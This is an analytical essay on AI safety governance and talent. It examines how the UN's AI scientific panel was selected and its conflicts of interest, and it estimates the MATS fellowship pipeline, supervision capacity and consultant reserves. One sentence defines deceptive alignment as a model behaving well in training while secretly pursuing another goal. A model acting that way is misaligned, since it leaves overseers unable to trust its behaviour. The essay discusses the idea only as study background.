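More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the UN panel. Before Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the names, the UN's digital office, its cultural agency UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Members serve for three years, and Guterres told a UN press conference that all of them would serve in a personal capacity. Nearly half come from developing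 regions, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), and the members' subjects include public health, cybersecurity and child development as well as machine learning.

The open call did not prevent complaints. The Inquirer reported that an American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. It also says the panel started without rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them and so passed a vague resolution.

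The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised it for presenting a smooth consensus, although the panel's mandate included documenting disagreements. They would have expected 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree. They also noticed that the report warns about developers testing their own models but relies heavily on the developers' evidence. And they found no explanation of why the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the harms of existing systems, a choice that matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The panel's critics come from a small pool too, since Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, as the paper discloses.

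Kahl views the UN's handling of conflicts of interest more favorably. He reports that officials assessed candidates' interests before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, such as having a member step aside. Both accounts can be right, because officials can check interests carefully without publishing them. But readers then have to trust the officials. That became harder in September 2026, when the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026).

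The panel's funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues object that the report doesn't give the amounts or conditions of this funding. Germany also helped fund LawZero, whose founder, Bengio, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. There is no sign that either grant affected the report, but a published list of interests would make the link easy to see.

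Bengio also sits on the EU panel, so he has a role in all three. A chair can't make 200 experts agree, but has more influence than an ordinary member over who writes the report and what comes first in it. A minister who finds the same conclusion in the International AI Safety Report and the UN report should check whether the two reports cite the same studies before treating them as independent confirmation.

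### What each safeguard costs

Publishing advisers' interests takes little work, since each adviser might need half a day to fill in a form. Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle these declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while a standing committee at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews them in confidence. In AI safety, advisers should also state on the form who mainly funds their employer, because one funder supports so many non-profits that readers learn very little from "works for a non-profit".

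Acting on the forms has more drawbacks. If a department barred everyone whose employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, it would lose many of the independent specialists and depend more on company staff. It would do better to accept these people, publish the link and make sure that some members of each panel have no connection to that funder. Having advisers step aside works for narrow questions, such as whether to fund their own organisation. But if three members of a four-person panel had to step aside, the department would again rely on one opinion.

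An open call can find people whom nobody in the circle would have suggested, but reading the applications takes time. At 15 minutes each, the UN's 2,600 applications would take one person 650 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work. A smaller department could reduce the reading by asking for a one-page answer to a real question. The call will do little good if the selectors choose the names they already know, so at least one of them should come from outside the field.

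Members from other disciplines need time to learn about AI, and they will slow everyone down in the first few meetings. United Nations University (2025), which studied how scientific panels reach consensus, recommends drawing on social science and local knowledge, and on companies' knowledge if the panel can avoid conflicts of interest. An aviation safety investigator would be a good choice for advising on a rule about reporting AI incidents. She would know why people fail to report mistakes, and she is unlikely to make the same errors as the AI specialists. She needs a full vote and a technical colleague to answer her questions, or the others may treat her as a guest.

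Recorded dissent gives opponents of a rule something to quote, and may irritate a minister who wanted a clear answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN panel, in which an advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions recorded in notes. A department can more simply have each adviser write half a page, with a probability, before the group meets. Advisers can change their minds afterwards, but the department will have a record of what each thought before hearing the most senior person speak.

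Outside review would have added very little to the cost of the International AI Safety Report. Three reviewers working for five days each at £800 a day would cost £12,000, less than 2% of the Mila contract. The day rate is invented, but even doubling it would keep the cost below 4%. The review could take two weeks, which is short enough for almost anything except an emergency. More extensive review can take too long. The IPCC reviews its drafts extensively, and its governments approve the summary line by line, but each cycle takes six or seven years, during which several generations of AI models would appear.

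Rotation is the hardest safeguard to maintain in a small field because it needs the most experts. A panel of ten with four-year terms needs 25 replacements over a decade, for a total of 35 members. That is between 9% and 18% of everyone who now has five years' experience, and many of the rest work for AI companies or wouldn't want the job. In a narrow speciality, such as testing whether models can help someone make a biological weapon, there may be nobody to replace a member. The department can keep such a specialist for longer and change the chair instead. Chairing a panel takes fairness and patience more than years in AI safety, so a retired judge or a former head of another regulator could do it.

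## Training newcomers and producing senior experts

A government can't replace its advisers regularly unless the field keeps producing new ones. The field can train newcomers and wait for them to become senior, or it can recruit people who are already senior in something else. It has put most of its effort into newcomers, through fellowships that usually last a few months. In 2026 these programmes expected to train more people than McAleese had counted in the whole field a year earlier, but employers said they had too few people to supervise the newcomers.

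### From a first course to supervising others

A computer science student who wants to work on AI risk will probably begin with an introductory course, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and may help run an AI safety group at her university. She then applies for a fellowship and does a research project under an experienced researcher. If the project goes well, she may get a job in the field, and after some years there she supervises others.

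In a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, recommended starting with a course because some mentors expect applicants to know basic ideas such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while secretly pursuing a different goal. He said a course also keeps fellows from starting a project before they can tell where the gaps in the research are. Kidd suggests applying to smaller programmes too, such as SPAR and ERA, because experience there strengthens a later application to MATS.

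Kidd's own career went through most of these stages. According to his forum profile, from 2018 to 2021 he organised a student group in Queensland for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He then joined the MATS pilot, which had about five participants, all nominated from an introductory course. He started working for MATS straight afterwards and became its co-executive director in 2022, a year before he finished his PhD in physics.

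Few newcomers will rise that quickly now that the field is larger. The median MATS fellow is 27. About 20% of fellows don't yet have an undergraduate degree, and about 15% have a PhD. A fellow of median age who finishes in 2026 will reach five years' experience in 2031, at 32, so this year's fellowships can't relieve the current shortage of senior people.

Student groups could also supply people to run courses and fellowships, but most of their organisers want to be researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains that these organisers usually study computer science or a related subject, and technical jobs pay better.

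### How MATS selects and trains its fellows

MATS is the largest fellowship of this kind. It began in late 2021 and had supported more than 500 researchers by January 2026. Its next cohort starts on 19 January 2027, and applications closed on 6 September. Applicants had to write two long answers, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two referees. They could choose among seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy and governance, and systems security. Those who passed the first stage on the empirical track took one or two more tests. One is a coding test that takes three to five hours, and another measures "research taste", the ability to pick questions worth studying.

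Each track contains several streams, and each stream has a research agenda and one or more mentors. Applicants who get this far choose streams and answer questions about them. The mentors may interview applicants or set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, has asked applicants to spend ten hours finding something interesting and then present it. Mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, and MATS matches applicants with mentors using both sides' preferences.

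Predicting which applicants will do well is hard. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which appears to use the programme's own records, compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave. The information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings, perhaps because MATS admitted few weak coders and the analysis was therefore comparing good ones with very good ones. The analysis is unsigned, so its results need confirming. If they are right, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done as well as those it admits.

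The main programme lasts twelve weeks. Fellows usually choose a project with their mentor in the early weeks. Past cohorts wrote a research plan and then presented a poster at a symposium. A MATS research manager meets each fellow regularly, comments on plans and helps when a project stalls.

Fellows can then apply to continue for six to twelve months. Their mentor has to endorse them, and reviewers judge the plan and the poster without knowing whose they are. MATS said in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continued, and MATS (2026) put the share at over 80% when it advertised an additional autumn cohort. MATS's review of the 2024 extension found that mentors were less involved than in the main programme and research managers helped fellows more.

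The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. The table shows the sizes given in MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and the share of applicants admitted. The last percentage is based on the unsigned analysis, which gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
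| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | About 5.5% |

When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS offered summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which leaves $13,800 of Kidd's figure for housing, meals, staff and everything else. For winter 2027, the stipend is $19,200 and the computing budget is $24,000. If the other costs are unchanged and fellows spend the whole computing budget, an extra fellow now costs about $57,000. Kidd didn't say whether his figure covered the extension, which lasts at least twice as long as the programme.

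### The fellowship figures for 2026

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Zurek also found roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guessed that several hundred people complete them each year. These figures are rough, since the total for research fellows has no stated source and the acceptance rates come from research Zurek had not yet published.

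When programmes each accept fewer than 3% of applicants, the share of people who get into at least one can be higher, because people can apply to several. Someone who applies to five such programmes, each with an independent 3% chance, has a 14% chance of at least one offer. The chances aren't really independent, because a strong applicant will appeal to several programmes, but rejections still outnumber rejected people because the same person can be rejected more than once.

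Most figures on what trainees do afterwards come from MATS. It long reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked in AI safety, and now reports 75% for pre-2026 alumni. The drop may be because newer alumni have had less time to find work, or because jobs have become scarcer. In a 2024 MATS survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. This suggests that about a third of respondents had found a job by applying, so the figures for alumni "working in AI safety" probably include many who were living on grants, studying or already employed.

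The 80% figure also can't be right for every fellowship. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year. That would more than double McAleese's count, but the earlier estimates put growth at 17% to 40% a year. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, or they must measure different things.

Some people complete more than one fellowship, which explains part of the gap. A student who completes SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer could be counted twice. If the average person completed one and a half programmes in the year, which is a guess, 2,250 fellowships would mean 1,500 people. Some of them were already working in the field, and some who "stay" in the field go on to another fellowship instead of a job.

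McAleese's count is also probably too low. In a forum comment, Kidd estimated that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs. He gave no method, but he is well placed to guess because his organisation trains many of the people in the field and had hired a contractor to count them.

A larger field would still have this problem. Suppose the field has 4,000 people, the top of Kidd's range, and grew by 40% in the past year. It would have had about 2,860 people a year ago. If 10% of them left, about 2,570 stayed and 1,430 joined, fewer than 1,600. With the planning figure of 2,000 people and growth of 17% to 40%, the same calculation gives only 460 to 710 recruits.

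Fellows overall must therefore stay in the field at a lower rate than MATS's alumni. If 1,500 different people finished fellowships and the field had room for 460 to 710 recruits, only 31% to 47% of the fellows could stay, even if every recruit had been a fellow. Zurek expected short and remote programmes to do worse than MATS, and was cautious about a separate summary of several programmes that also gave a figure of about 80%. A programme that admits people with little prior commitment may keep fewer of them but change more people's minds.

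### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS to find out why so many trained people couldn't get jobs. MATS published his account of what the interviews had in common.

The main obstacle for technical organisations was a lack of supervisors. An organisation may have the money for another researcher but nobody with time to train her, so it hires people who can set their own direction and be useful almost at once. To find them, it relies on people it trusts who have worked with the candidate, because it can learn less from publications and interviews about how much help someone will need. Newcomers therefore need experience to get hired, even though the job is where they would have gained it.

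Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution a similar account, saying that fast-growing organisations ask whether a recruit is worth the extra work of managing them and whether they could soon manage others. He said that some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others and that one manager at Anthropic had 18. However, some of the larger organisations MATS interviewed said that they had people who could supervise recruits but that internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

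AI tools are putting juniors at a disadvantage. Some teams at leading companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers get more from coding agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Kidd thinks young people have one advantage because they have often used the newest tools constantly, but a junior who works quickly with an agent may still take longer to notice its mistakes. If employers stop hiring juniors, they will have nobody to promote later.

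In governance, many candidates with strong technical skills didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. Interviewees thought people learn this by working in government, so they preferred to place fellows in policy offices rather than give them their own projects. MATS has since invited applications from policy professionals who know how government works, particularly those from national security, cybersecurity and nuclear policy.

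This evidence consists of one interviewer's impressions, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. Teichman said nobody had formally checked whether the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report had come true. MATS was also seeking donations. But its main finding, that employers can't absorb the juniors, is more credible than its praise for fellowships, because an organisation that trains juniors has little to gain by reporting it.

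### How many juniors the field can supervise

A rough calculation shows how tight the limit might be. Between about 220 and 370 people on McAleese's 2025 list would have five years' experience, depending on how many leave. If each supervised three juniors, there would be roughly 650 to 1,100 places. The three is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Juniors per supervisor | With 220 supervisors | With 370 supervisors |
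|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the ratio at MATS in summer 2026 | About 260 | About 440 |
| 3, the assumption used here | 660 | 1,110 |
| 10, the low end of what Kidd reports for OpenAI | 2,200 | 3,700 |

The bottom row is probably too high, because many of the people under an OpenAI manager need little help. The top row is too low for full-time supervisors, since MATS mentors usually have other jobs. Some experienced people never supervise anyone, because they prefer research or would be bad at supervising.

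Most of the supervision places are already taken. If 220 to 370 of the 1,100 people on the list are senior, the other 730 to 880 are junior. At the low end of the senior estimate, there are more juniors than places, and at the high end, about 380 places are free. If each junior needs two years of supervision, half the places open each year, or about 330 to 550. That is far fewer than 2,000 fellows, although many recruits need less supervision than this assumes.

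However, many more people offer to mentor than MATS accepts. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and MATS used 57. For winter 2026, it accepted 27% of prospective mentors. The field may therefore lack good supervisors, or money to employ juniors under them, more than it lacks people willing to try supervising. Mentoring a fellow for twelve weeks is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee.

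The limit would rise if people learned to supervise sooner. If 10% leave each year, the formula used earlier gives about 415 people on the list with three years' experience, compared with 217 with five. If three years were enough experience to supervise, the number of places would nearly double, to about 1,250.

Organisations can also divide the work between a senior researcher, who chooses the direction and judges the results, and a research manager, who handles the weekly meetings and keeps the project moving. Zurek points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, so more people could do the job. If this division let each senior person take five juniors instead of three, there would be 1,100 to 1,850 places. But MATS's interviews and work by BlueDot suggest that research managers are also hard to find.

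### Professionals who arrive with long careers

In 2026 interviews, 18 professionals described trying to move into AI safety from other careers. They averaged about 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. Thirteen of them called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in all. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what she had submitted. Job advertisements combined several roles under titles that nobody outside the field would search for. Some employers asked which events candidates had attended and which programmes they had completed, which mostly shows how long someone has been part of the community. Many candidates got no feedback,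 so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had described it in the wrong words.

At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to try, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and unpaid work. Seven reached a point where they felt they couldn't go on. Five turned to building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a new organisation.

A public-health worker with more than twenty years' experience, most of it in government, said several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. This is one person's account, but it is striking because MATS found that governance candidates lack government experience.

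Employers had reasons to be careful. One had received 670 applications for a single post, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. AI tools have made applications easy to write, and some CVs match the advertisement suspiciously closely. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. At another organisation, people with impressive records in operations did badly on trial tasks, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A bad appointment can also seriously harm a small organisation, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk one.

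Kidd argues that jobs requiring specialist knowledge, leadership or independent work will always be selective. He accepts that many jobs in finance, law and human resources need neither specialist skills nor deep commitment to the cause. But MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs, because so many people apply.

The 18 interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about the problem, so people who had moved easily were less likely to take part. Many of them wanted jobs in operations or management instead of research or policy advice. The interviews also can't show whether the rejected candidates would have done well.

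In at least one case, an organisation hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough about the subject within weeks and made the organisation much more effective. Employers disagreed about whether an outsider could manage researchers as easily.

A government department doesn't have to copy the field's hiring habits. It already knows how to assess experience in public health or arms control, and it can give a new adviser a few months to learn about AI safety. It could also borrow from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national test of writing and analysis, and every federal agency recognised the result. Fellows then had two paid years to find out whether they suited the work. AI safety has no single employer that could impose such a test, but several organisations could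 agree to share one, or at least refer good candidates to each other.

### Machine-learning consultants as a reserve

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, tried to find out how many employees of technology consultancies can do machine-learning research. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, which together employed about 3.27 million people.

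The researchers looked for people who could build and train a model from scratch, find out why training had gone wrong, and turn a research paper into working code. Two reviewers first classified 585 LinkedIn CVs by hand. The researchers then tested keyword searches and language models on the same CVs and combined the six best methods. The combination found 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted about 7% of the others.

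Schons and colleagues' central estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The interval is wide because such people are very rare in large firms. In a firm with 100,000 employees, 100 of them qualified, the method would find 79 of the qualified people but wrongly include about 7,400 others. The researchers correct for this by assuming how common the skill is in firms of each size, so their totals for the largest firms depend heavily on that assumption. When they applied the method to Anthropic using only keyword data, it found nine qualified people among 2,000 staff, which they call implausibly low.

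About half of the estimated 1,121 work at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, where they make up roughly 2% of the staff. A government or funder looking for consultants would do better to start with these smaller firms than with a famous firm where one employee in several thousand might qualify.

To test what such firms can do, the researchers also approached 97 companies, some from outside the 403, and received 20 applications. Eight companies did a three-day trial with the equivalent of two full-time people. They had to add a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge to existing research code. Three scored above 90%, two scored 50 to 70% and earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. With only eight companies, the true pass rate among similar firms could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

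AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30 to 40% on the same task. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since, so agents might well pass it now. It would make sense to give the task to a current model before paying consultants for this kind of work.

Even the best consultants wanted a "vision holder", an outside expert such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the project should achieve. Hiring them would therefore add skilled workers but not senior experts. It would still help if directing a team of consultants took one researcher less time than training the same number of juniors, but the trial didn't measure this. A department could reasonably hire such a firm to repeat a company's test, but not to tell a minister what the result means for the law.

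### What a funder could choose

The table compares five ways to spend $1 million. The salaries of $200,000 a year for supervisors and mid-career entrants are assumptions.

| Choice | What $1 million buys | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More entry fellowships | 17 to 24 extra MATS fellows | 75% of MATS's pre-2026 alumni work in the field, by its own count | Too few jobs with supervision |
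| Supervisors and research managers | Five for a year, with about 15 junior places | MATS's 23 interviews | Good candidates are hard to find |
| Placements in policy offices | About 50 for six months, if €1 million is spent at the Talos Network's rate of €20,000 | Employers say governance candidates lack government experience | Few governance interviews; junior placements don't produce senior advisers quickly |
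| Salaries for mid-career entrants | Ten for six months | The 2026 interviews show people willing to move | A small sample that volunteered |
| Consultants | Between 1.6 and 12 years of one person's work, at $45 to $350 an hour | Five of eight companies passed a trial | They need a senior researcher to direct them |

More entry fellowships generally look like the weakest choice, although MATS has the best-documented results. The field already has more fellows than it can employ, and an extra 24 would compete for the same jobs. A funder could reasonably make an exception for skills that few programmes teach, such as information security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required that skill.

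Paying for supervisors addresses the problem employers describe, but nobody has shown how many more juniors an organisation could hire with each extra supervisor. Kidd has said MATS wants to start a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. A funder could support such a scheme on condition that each resident spends part of the week supervising juniors, then count how many of those juniors can work independently two years later.

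For governance, a funder should prioritize government placements over more stand-alone research projects. It could also pay experienced officials to spend six months learning about AI safety before returning to government. Their departments would then have someone who already knows how to pass a law, and wouldn't have to wait for a young newcomer to learn.

Funders also need people to judge these proposals. Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and paid for the consultants study, takes MATS fellows as junior grantmakers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the fellows help lead grant investigations for a team that gave out more than $150 million in 2025. This is useful training, but a funder that relies partly on former fellows' advice when choosing between fellowships and other options should also get an outside opinion.

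Although 75% of MATS alumni work in the field, this doesn't show that MATS put them there, since many applicants were already determined to join. Kidd himself says the programme mainly speeds people up. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned summary of a voluntary alumni survey, reports that 32 people credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 21 with a mentor's reference. A CV or a reference may help one candidate get ahead of another without adding anyone to the field. Better evidence about fellowships would be easy to collect.

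Kidd has discussed testing this with a randomised trial. MATS could admit its strongest applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 120 for the last 60 places. If 80% of those admitted by lot and 60% of those turned away were working in AI safety two years later, two cohorts would probably be enough to rule out chance. Those turned away could still join other programmes or find jobs, so the comparison would show how much MATS adds to what its applicants would have done anyway.
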